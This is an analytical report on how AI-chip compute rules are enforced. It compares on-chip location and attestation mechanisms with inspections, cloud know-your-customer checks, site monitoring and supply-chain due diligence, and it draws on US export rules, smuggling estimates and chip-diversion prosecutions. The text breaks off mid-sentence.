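# On-chip governance of AI chips compared with data-center inspection, cloud oversight and other ways of enforcing compute rules

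## AI chips, compute rules and five ways to enforce them

On-chip governance means using features built into AI chips to enforce rules on who may own the chips, where they may be located and how they may be used. AI chips here are data-center processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or the newer B200. The computing power they supply for training and running AI models is called compute, and it is measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Governments regulate compute partly because it is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing, while an advanced chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars and comes from a handful of companies.

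A compute rule is a law or treaty provision on who may hold AI chips, where they may be held, or what they may be used for. Enforcement can be built into the chips. Officials can also inspect data centers, require cloud companies to check their customers, search for large data centers from the air or space, or require sellers to vet their buyers. The value of on-chip features depends on how much the other four methods already cover.

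### Why a large model needs thousands of chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes a very large body of text or other data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 and modest by current standards, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common for training, and a large run gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. A single chip would therefore need about 3,000 years. Meta used some 16,000 of them, enough to do the same arithmetic in a little over two months.

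Training a large model also takes many chips because of its memory needs. The 405 billion parameters fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 holds 80, so even eleven chips would have little room left for the working data that training adds. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers place them close together and connect them with very fast links. Once a model is trained, each copy needs only a small group of chips to run, and a company with many users can spread thousands of copies over many buildings. An enforcer looking for a big training run can therefore usually look for a big site, but this method is much less reliable for finding chips that only serve users.

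Chips differ in computing power, so a common unit is useful for comparing them. One H100-equivalent is the compute that one H100 supplies. A B200 counts as a little over two H100-equivalents when measured by raw arithmetic speed.

### From designer to user

Nvidia and AMD design chips and send the plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry or a separate packaging company joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then mount the packaged chips in servers, commonly eight to a machine. The largest cloud companies order in bulk, while smaller buyers often go through a distributor, which buys wholesale, or a reseller further down the supply chain. The servers end up in a data center, whose operator may own them or only supply the floor space,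 power and cooling.

Compute providers, which can be large cloud companies or smaller specialists, rent out the computing power of AI chips. Renters log in remotely and sometimes sublet their access.

Each time a chip is handed over, the two parties involved have a record of it, but often nobody else does. Nvidia knows which server maker received the chip, the reseller knows the next buyer, the data-center operator can find the rack, and the compute provider has an account name and payment history. Only the renter knows for certain what the program on the chip is for. To establish where a particular chip is, whose customer is using it and for what, an enforcer needs information from several of these parties, some of them in other countries and some with reasons to withhold it. People who divert chips, moving them from the declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one, exploit the gaps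 between these records.

### Three kinds of compute rule

Export controls apply to the chip. They require a seller to get a government license before sending certain chips to certain countries or companies, so compliance depends on where the chip is and who controls it.

Domestic rules triggered by the size of a training run apply to the developer instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and requires developers above it to publish a safety framework, among other things. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more operations than the EU threshold but fewer than California's, which Meta's 16,000 chips would have needed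 about six months to reach. The location of the chips hardly matters for these rules. The regulator needs to know how many operations the training used, and the developer normally counts them.

No international limits on compute exist yet. States could agree to cap the size of training runs, or to declare every cluster of chips above a certain size and let the others check the declaration. This kind of rule would be the hardest to enforce, because no state has legal power over another, each has secrets in its data centers to keep from rivals, and a declaration is worth little unless someone can also rule out undeclared chips.

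### US chip export rules in December 2026

Export controls have the longest enforcement record of any kind of compute rule, and the United States runs the most important ones through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS released the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The controls define an advanced chip mainly by its "total processing performance", which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold has been 4,800 since 2023, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwanese factories, because US law extends to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology in specified ways.

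In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have gone much further. This "AI Diffusion Rule" would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries, and would have controlled the parameters of some advanced models as well as the chips. It was never put into practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments protested, and that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure which parts still reflected BIS policy.

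A less famous measure from the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), has lasted. It applies early in the supply chain, where foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless the designer has approved or authorized status, or they can rebut the presumption in another permitted way.

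Policy toward China then loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had generally presumed it would refuse licenses for advanced chips there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, allows case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory; the B200 is too powerful to qualify. The conditions are quite demanding on paper. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States. Production for China may not take foundry capacity away from American buyers. The final recipient must also run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, so BIS is relying on the buyer in China to police its own customers.

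The latest change came in November 2026. Commerce's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), carries the date November 15 and mentions only remote access. The country restrictions are in the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS filed for public inspection on November 16 and which took effect on publication three days later. (It writes "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.) It does four things that matter here:

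- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, as do re-exports to these countries and transfers within them. BIS gives a higher-than-normal risk of diversion as the reason, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries.
- Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from that requirement, provided the exporter reports the transaction.
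- Data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries come under a new license requirement. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

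The older license requirements for China and other countries of concern remain. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also narrows the ways a foundry can rebut the presumption about a designer's chip. Because it is an interim final rule, it already binds exporters, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so details may still change.

Its first effects showed that Nvidia can control shipments far down the supply chain, while a country that receives the chips may not know who has them. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), and companies such as Dell and Supermicro told their buyers. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. A few days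 later, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the country had asked Washington for the names of the firms importing advanced Nvidia chips. He said the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers in Malaysia, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). As the host state, meaning the state where the chips are located, Malaysia can send officials to a building, but it doesn't know which buildings hold the chips. The November rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, among other penalties.

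### Five ways to enforce a compute rule

This report uses three terms to compare the methods. An evasion route is a way of obtaining or using compute that breaks a compute rule. A method's coverage is the set of evasion routes it can detect or block. Its added value is what it contributes beyond the other available methods, and this can be small even when its coverage is wide.

**Hardware mechanisms** are features of a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) that report on the chip or limit its use. Secrets stored in the hardware protect these features. They depend on the chip's designer to build them, either voluntarily or because the law requires it, and the designer or a government agency receives the reports. Depending on the feature, a report might cover the chip's identity, its rough location or some aspect of its workload. Nobody has to enter the data center,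 so the host state's permission is not technically necessary. The chip's owner must keep it connected or accept the consequences when the reports stop.

**Data-center inspection** sends people to the site, where they can count chips, read serial numbers, examine the cabling and ask for logs. The inspectors may come from the host state, the exporting state or, under a treaty, an international body. Export-control officials already do a narrow version of this, called an end-use check, in which they visit to confirm that the declared user has the goods and is using them as declared. A foreign inspector needs the host state's consent and the operator's cooperation at the time of the visit, and a promise made at the time of sale doesn't guarantee either.

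Cloud oversight works through **know-your-customer (KYC) duties**, which require a seller or compute provider to identify its customers and watch for warning signs. The provider sees identity documents, payments, and how many chips each customer rents and for how long. A regulator needs legal power over the provider or other leverage, such as the threat of cutting off its chip supply. The customer consents by signing the contract, though a customer with something to hide may sign in another company's name.

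**Power and site monitoring** relies on large clusters being hard to hide. Sixteen thousand H100s draw about 11 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Intelligence agencies and independent researchers can look for the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations in satellite images without anyone's consent. Electricity records are more informative, but the utility or the host state has to hand them over. Neither source shows which chips are inside.

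Finally, in **supply-chain due diligence**, each company from foundry to reseller checks the next party before shipping. It checks who owns the buyer, whether the buyer's address is real, and whether the buyer has a data center that could plausibly hold the chips it ordered. The state that regulates the seller can require these checks without asking the host state, and a buyer that refuses to answer doesn't get the chips. The seller mostly loses its leverage after the sale, unless the contract gives it a right to later information.

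### What "on-chip" covers

The first of these methods is really a family, and its members differ more in cost and readiness than the shared name suggests.

At one end of the range, on-chip governance uses hardware that already exists. Each Nvidia H100 is made with a device key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages and so prove its identity. Nvidia uses such keys for attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware or work. A cloud customer can then check that a machine is genuine before trusting it with confidential data. New firmware or supporting software could use the same key to enforce compute rules. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The Chip Security Act,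 introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. Firmware and software updates can in principle reach chips already in use, provided that their owners install them.

Firmware could eventually limit a chip as well as report on it. It might let the chip run at full speed only while the chip holds a current digital license, and a regulator could decline to renew the license of a chip that had gone missing. This requires more from the hardware, which must stop the owner from reinstalling older firmware without the restriction or reusing an expired license. A chip designed without that threat in mind may not be able to prevent either.

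The on-chip mechanisms furthest from use need circuits that designers would still have to develop. A separate security processor, in a package that erases its keys if someone opens it, could record or restrict traffic between chips. In principle, this could support claims about the size of a training run, which a location check cannot do. But a new chip takes years to go from design to volume production, and millions of chips without these circuits are already in use.

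People who argue that on-chip governance is cheap and nearly ready usually mean firmware and existing keys, while those who argue that it could verify a treaty between rivals tend to assume the new circuits.

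## Which evasion routes each mechanism can detect

### Coverage and added value

A route can belong to a mechanism's coverage even if the mechanism catches only one breach in twenty. Comparing mechanisms therefore also takes a probability for each route. Suppose the checks already in place catch a fraction D of the breaches on some route, and one more mechanism would raise that to D′. Its added value on the route is D′ − D. Weighting each route by its share *w* of all illicit compute gives a total:

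added value = Σ *w* × (D′ − D), summed over the routes

If inspectors already find 60% of diverted chips, even a perfect location check can raise that share by only 40 percentage points. A mediocre mechanism could easily be more valuable on a route that nobody monitors.

The weights change over time because people who want chips move to whichever route is easiest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, argues that a verification system catches violators about as often as its weakest part does. If a violator can choose among three routes with detection rates of 80%, 60% and 10%, raising the 60% to 90% makes no difference, while raising the 10% to 30% increases the chance of detection by 20 percentage points. This assumes that the violator can switch routes without extra expense or difficulty, which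 is probably more realistic for a government planning a secret training run than for a smuggler who relies on one friend at a reseller.

Enforcing a compute rule can mean preventing a breach, detecting it, attributing it to someone or punishing them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, shows that a discrepancy can be detected without being attributed to anyone. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The two figures differ by about 50,000 chips, but the comparison doesn't show where those chips went or who moved them. Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

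Attribution is even harder between states. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer was to blame for a breach, or whether a company had its government's backing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and host governments to report breaches that they are well placed to notice. A report from the provider would then suggest that the customer was to blame, while a failure to report would suggest that the provider was complicit.

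Penalties come only after a breach. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", treats this as a serious weakness and calls for compliance that is built in from the start. A chip that refuses to run without a valid license would prevent some breaches. But as Baker and colleagues point out, such a lock gives assurance only after someone has tracked down the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, that could supply unlocked chips. Finding them is also detection work, and it relies mostly on methods other than on-chip mechanisms.

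### Location, user, use and undeclared sites

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides verification into three types. End-location verification confirms that chips remain where the license allows, end-user verification confirms that whoever buys or accesses the compute is legitimate, and end-use verification confirms that nobody is using it for a prohibited purpose. The guide covers only methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could have working in about a year.

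There are better tools for checking a chip's location than its user or end use. Officials can visit, an auditor can direct a video walkthrough, or a trusted server can time the chip's reply. To check users, exporters can search corporate filings for links to restricted companies before they ship, but this doesn't monitor anyone after the sale. The main method for checking end use is to compare the buyer's declared use with its known line of business. A weather-forecasting company that says it is buying chips for weather forecasting will pass this check even if it later uses them for something else.

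Cloud providers could supply better evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes twice-yearly reports to BIS or accredited auditors on how much compute each customer used, which the provider would calculate as

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

A customer running 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak for 30 days would perform about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An auditor would learn how much arithmetic the customer did but would still have to find out what it was for.

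A chip can pass a check on some of these facts and fail on another. Suppose a B200 is in its declared rack in a Malaysian data center, and its declared owner rents it to a company from an arms-embargoed country. A check on location or ownership would find nothing wrong. "User" covers both the owner of a chip and whoever rents it, and an enforcer who has verified one may know nothing about the other.

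All three categories also start from something the enforcer already knows about: a licensed chip, a named buyer or a customer with an account. A fourth problem is finding sites that nobody has declared. An inspector can confirm every entry on a list of data centers without learning whether the list is complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, notes that a treaty with a compute threshold has to verify all the compute above it, so the list's completeness matters as much as its accuracy. Baker and colleagues make the search for undeclared clusters, including those inside known data centers, a separate goal. The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar problem with nuclear plants, and its inspectors check buildings during construction for hidden rooms and piping.

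How much it matters to know the exact location of chips depends on the rule. An export-control officer who learns that a chip has left Malaysia for China has found a breach, even without the address. Location matters more for a treaty that caps training runs, because one large hidden site could defeat the treaty.

### Seven routes against five mechanisms

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting secret training runs and data centers by whose cooperation they need. States can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence on their own. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the suspected state's consent, and location tracking or automatic reporting by chips needs an agreement that involves the manufacturers. The paper gives an example of how a state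 might defeat each method, such as building underground, doctoring logs or relying on older chips.

The table below applies this reasoning to seven evasion routes and the five mechanisms, and also draws on the limits that Baker et al. and Avellar describe. "Detects" means a mechanism working as designed would produce evidence of the breach by itself. "Helps" means it would narrow a search or back up a suspicion from elsewhere. "Blind" means its results would look the same with or without the breach. The hardware column assumes location checks that use the keys in current chips.

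| Evasion route | Hardware mechanisms | Data-center inspection | Cloud KYC duties | Power and site monitoring | Supply-chain due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a front company | Helps: shows if chips leave the declared area, but not who controls the buyer | Helps: an empty site exposes the front, a working one does not | Blind: the buyer owns its chips and rents nothing | Helps: images can show a site too small for the order | Detects: ownership checks can reveal the real buyer |
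| Diversion after delivery | Detects: the chip answers from too far away, or stops answering | Detects: serial numbers are missing on the day of the visit | Blind: providers identify renters and do not trace chips | Helps: the site draws too little power for its declared chips | Helps: flags risky buyers, but only before the sale |
| Renting abroad | Blind: the chip is where it should be | Helps: customer logs, if the operator opens them | Detects: the provider knows who pays and for how many chips | Blind: the load is the same for any renter | Helps: sellers can demand customer checks as a condition of sale |
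| Splitting a job among providers | Blind: every chip is in its proper place | Blind: each site shows a job of ordinary size | Helps: each provider knows one share, and someone must add them up | Blind: no single site stands out | Blind: no chip changes hands |
| Misdeclared use on privately owned chips | Blind: location checks do not record workloads | Helps: logs and staff interviews, though owners can doctor logs | Blind: no provider is involved | Helps: power patterns may separate training from serving users | Helps: an implausible declared use stands out before the sale |
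| Undeclared site | Helps: silent chips are a warning without an address | Blind: inspectors need to know where to go | Blind: a hidden operator files no reports | Detects: buildings, cooling and substations are hard to hide | Helps: orders for specialized equipment leave a trail |
| Chips made without governance features | Blind: the chip cannot answer | Detects: inspectors can count chips of any make | Helps: identifies renters whatever the chip, if the owner rents it out | Helps: any large cluster needs power and cooling | Helps: foundries can question a suspect designer, unless the state has its own |

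On-chip mechanisms are most effective at detecting diversion after delivery. Inspection can detect it too, but the main advantage of hardware is more frequent checks, since a server can query thousands of chips every day while an inspector might visit once a year. Wasil and colleagues judged in 2024 that tracking needed further hardware research. Avellar now counts signal timing among the near-term methods because it can use attestation features that chips already have.

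A location check can't help detect restricted companies renting chips abroad, however good the check becomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote cloud access "a path of least resistance" for these companies in February, when renting was still mostly lawful. The November rule made part of this trade an evasion route, and cloud KYC duties are the only mechanism in the table that detects it directly.

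Front companies can also enter the supply chain before a finished chip exists. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, so a feature built into Nvidia's products would not have detected these. TSMC might have stopped the orders by checking more carefully who had designed the chips.

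Two of the "blind" cells in the hardware column could change if chips kept signed records of their workloads that owners couldn't forge or delete. An enforcer could then check the declared use of privately owned chips and perhaps match the pieces of a split job. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work, but they list identifying disguised code and data among the unsolved problems.

The five columns leave out whistleblowers, who could report a breach on any row. Large AI projects involve many people who could come forward. Meta, for example, named 529 contributors to Llama 3. Whistleblower programs also need no new technology. However, a violator can keep the number of people involved small, and AI systems that take over engineering work may reduce it further.

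None of these mechanisms would detect distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The stronger model's owner has already used the compute that made the answers good, on chips it holds legally, and only text crosses the border. The copying developer still needs some chips, but it may need far fewer than it would to reach the same ability alone, so its own training can stay below any compute threshold. The company that sells access to the stronger model might notice suspicious accounts, but it would be checking who uses its model rather than who uses compute.

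### How much smuggling goes undetected

Nobody knows the baseline detection rate for chip smuggling, which is an input to the formula for added value. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be roughly a third of China's total compute, and the top of the range would mean that most of China's AI compute was smuggled.

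Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points. To estimate diversion, it built a database of allegations from indictments and investigative journalism. The alleged diversions totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of which came from the Supermicro prosecution and the Megaspeed discrepancy. Epoch AI then adjusted the total down for allegations that might be false or overstated and up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

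The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Both inputs are very uncertain, ranging from 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and from about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. A further adjustment covers chips that buyers obtain outside the gray market. The median resale estimate is 700,000 chips, and the 90% interval extends to 2.3 million. The published total combines the resale and diversion estimates, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities.

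The two methods agree reasonably well, but their inputs are so uncertain that this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI's figures also resemble an earlier estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, but Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

The detection rate matters so much because it goes in the denominator. If observers have found a quantity A of smuggled compute, and they find a fraction d of everything that moves, the true total is A/d. Epoch AI's median for d is about 25%, so a diversion median of 530,000 implies roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents of observed smuggling after the discounts. With A held there, a detection rate of 80% would put the total at about 165,000, and a rate of 10% at 1.3 million. That is an eightfold difference from one unknown. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the accuracy of the allegations,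 by comparison, moves the total by a factor of about 1.5. (The main text gives 10% to 80% as the 90% range for detection, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.)

Epoch AI's 25% is an analogy, not a measurement, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It also defines "detected" generously, counting chips that investigators learned about long after they had gone. Catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments, so a regime could have a respectable detection rate while preventing very little. The estimate doesn't cover chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

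### What two checks catch together

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to layers of Swiss cheese, with each layer covering holes in the others. Two independent checks that each catch half of all breaches will together catch

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 75%

A third check of the same quality would bring the total to 87.5%. A check of this quality therefore adds 50, 25 or 12.5 percentage points, depending only on how many are already in place.

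Checks on chips are often not independent, however. Suppose one check compares the buyer's declared owner with public filings, and another sends an official to the declared address. Both begin with the exporter's records. Say that in 30% of breaches someone has falsified those records well enough to defeat both checks, and that in the other 70% each check succeeds five times in seven. Each still catches 50% overall, but the pair catches only

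0.7 × (1 − (2/7)²) ≈ 64%

The additional check now adds 14 points instead of 25, and it would add nothing if the two checks always missed the same breaches.

A satellite image is independent of the exporter's paperwork, but a signed location reply from a chip is only partly independent, because the enforcer still needs a reliable record of where that chip is supposed to be.

The order of the checks also matters. Avellar suggests using signal timing as the first check and sending inspectors, or asking for video, when something looks wrong. This reduces the number of expensive visits and protects honest owners from false alarms. But if timing flags half of all breaches and a visit confirms half of those, the enforcer has proof of only 25% of breaches. Visits prompted by timing also never reach the breaches that timing missed, so it makes sense to keep some visits random.

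A violator trying to defeat an on-chip feature may need engineers to find a flaw or technicians to tamper with machines, and any of them could report the violation. Baker and colleagues therefore expect whistleblower programs to strengthen the technical checks.

### Heim's argument about hardware

Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher and co-author of the RAND paper, published the essay *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* on his website in 2024. It argues that hardware adds value over software in only two ways. Hardware can resist tampering by the owner, and it can enforce a rule from the moment of purchase, without the owner installing anything.

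A usage report or a license check can run as ordinary software, which is enough if the regulator trusts the company operating the chips. If the regulator doesn't, the hardware must withstand tampering by someone with physical access to the chip and unlimited time. On this view, the case for hardware depends on its tamper resistance in the situations that test it most.

The security record is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and they cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Flaws in the circuits themselves usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) favors developing such mechanisms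 but lists robust protection against well-resourced attackers as an open problem. iPhones provide some evidence that security can improve. They were once easy to jailbreak, but there is no publicly known method for current ones with up-to-date software.

One reply to Heim is that tamper resistance doesn't have to be perfect. Avellar considers a mechanism worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. Whether it does depends on the kind of attack. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would need a long time to open them one by one, but a firmware flaw that works on one chip may quickly work on all of them. Baker and colleagues propose instead that chips only have to show signs of tampering, which inspectors would look for in random inspections. This lowers the demands on the hardware but makes its value depend on inspectors getting access to the chips.

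Privacy may be another benefit. CNAS (2024) presented hardware mechanisms as a possible alternative to intrusive surveillance of how people use AI, and a chip could in principle confirm that a workload complies without revealing the model or the data. Heim's argument still partly applies, since a rival would believe the confirmation only if the chip's owner couldn't have faked it.

Hardware and software are also less distinct than the argument implies. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a "pure-software" location check looked feasible and relatively cheap. This check still relies on the chip's device key, so its tamper resistance comes from hardware that Nvidia built for other customers.

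Enforcement from purchase onward also has gaps. A chip in a crate or warehouse can't respond to a server, so a location check offers little while a diverter may be moving it. Chips already in use would also need new firmware, which an owner who plans to divert them has good reason not to install.

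## Paper records and cryptographic identity in the resale of chips

A chip's identity is which chip it is, and its custody is who holds it now. A serial number on a label or a device key inside the chip identifies it, but neither shows who holds it, because the chip can change hands without either one changing. An enforcer who finds an H100 in Shenzhen needs its identity to tie it to a particular export, and a custody record to work out who passed it on.

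### What sellers check before a sale

A seller's due diligence usually starts with an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the chips, where and for what. The seller can also search corporate filings for the people behind the buyer. It must watch for what BIS calls "red flags", such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a buyer who turns down routine installation. Invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts follow the goods, and the serial numbers should match at both ends.

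*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing these records by sampling. An auditor would pick chips at random and trace each one through the documents, from the manufacturer to the building where it should be. The guide rates this check's effectiveness as low. People can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies, so the check would probably catch only violators of low to moderate sophistication.

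Resale weakens the records further. The few major distributors sell to a large, scattered network of small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that it planned to divert them. They must ask questions if they see a red flag, and they may not deliberately avoid information, but they have little chance of noticing a red flag three sales later. US law still applies to the chips abroad, and BIS can fine a foreign reseller, but it generally needs help from the foreign government to read the reseller's books.

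If each seller in a chain records its buyer correctly 95% of the time, the record will still be correct after four sales in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴). This calculation assumes that errors are accidental, but someone diverting chips needs only one false record and can choose which sale to falsify.

BIS can use license applications and export filings to see how many chips a company has received over time, but the company may have a very different number today. The general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs, except from Data Center Validated End Users, operators BIS has approved in advance, who also report to it twice a year.

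### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker and contractor. The account that follows consists of the prosecution's allegations, taken mainly from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

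Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The servers went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

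As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. If the allegations are true, compliance staff spotted the warning signs, but senior people overrode them.

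An audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China and the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection. Some of the replicas reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before that inspection, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

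Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement November 12. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw and Chang did.

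### Other prosecutions and what trade records show

In the other US cases that EconoTimes compares, the paperwork allegedly misstated different facts. In a Tampa case, it allegedly misrepresented the buyer. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a real-estate deal, bought chips that were bound for China. In Los Angeles, the shipping papers allegedly gave a false destination, naming Malaysia or Singapore, where exports needed no license at the time. In Houston, the paperwork allegedly misidentified the goods, and a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels from "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't exist.

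A corporate search might have caught the realtor, but it would have been much less useful in Los Angeles, where the paperwork looked valid when the goods left. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for Malaysia and Singapore unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, so BIS would at least see an application from other buyers.

The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges in October against Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, who allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

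Court records cover only the people investigators caught. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for chips in procurement and trade records instead. In Chinese procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, often as small items in much larger contracts. In Southeast Asian trade data, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

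These are tiny amounts. The 50 shipments are worth about half a percent of what Company-1 allegedly bought, and Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and says its figures almost certainly understate the problem. Its method can't find servers in unmarked boxes or in shipments labeled as tea or toys, as smugglers have reportedly done (CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025).

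The procurement records also show why it matters to identify individual chips. An earlier fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), lists a contract in which a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. The United States has restricted the A100 only since October 2022, two years after it went on sale. Unless the four chips can be identified, it is hard to tell whether they were smuggled into China or entered legally and were resold there.

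### How a chip proves its identity

Anyone who can read a serial number can print it on another sticker. Cryptographic identity relies instead on a secret that never leaves the chip. The chip holds a private key, which is the device key, and anyone may have the matching public key. The public key can confirm that the private key signed a message, but there is no practical way to calculate the private key from it. A system for tracking chips would work like this:

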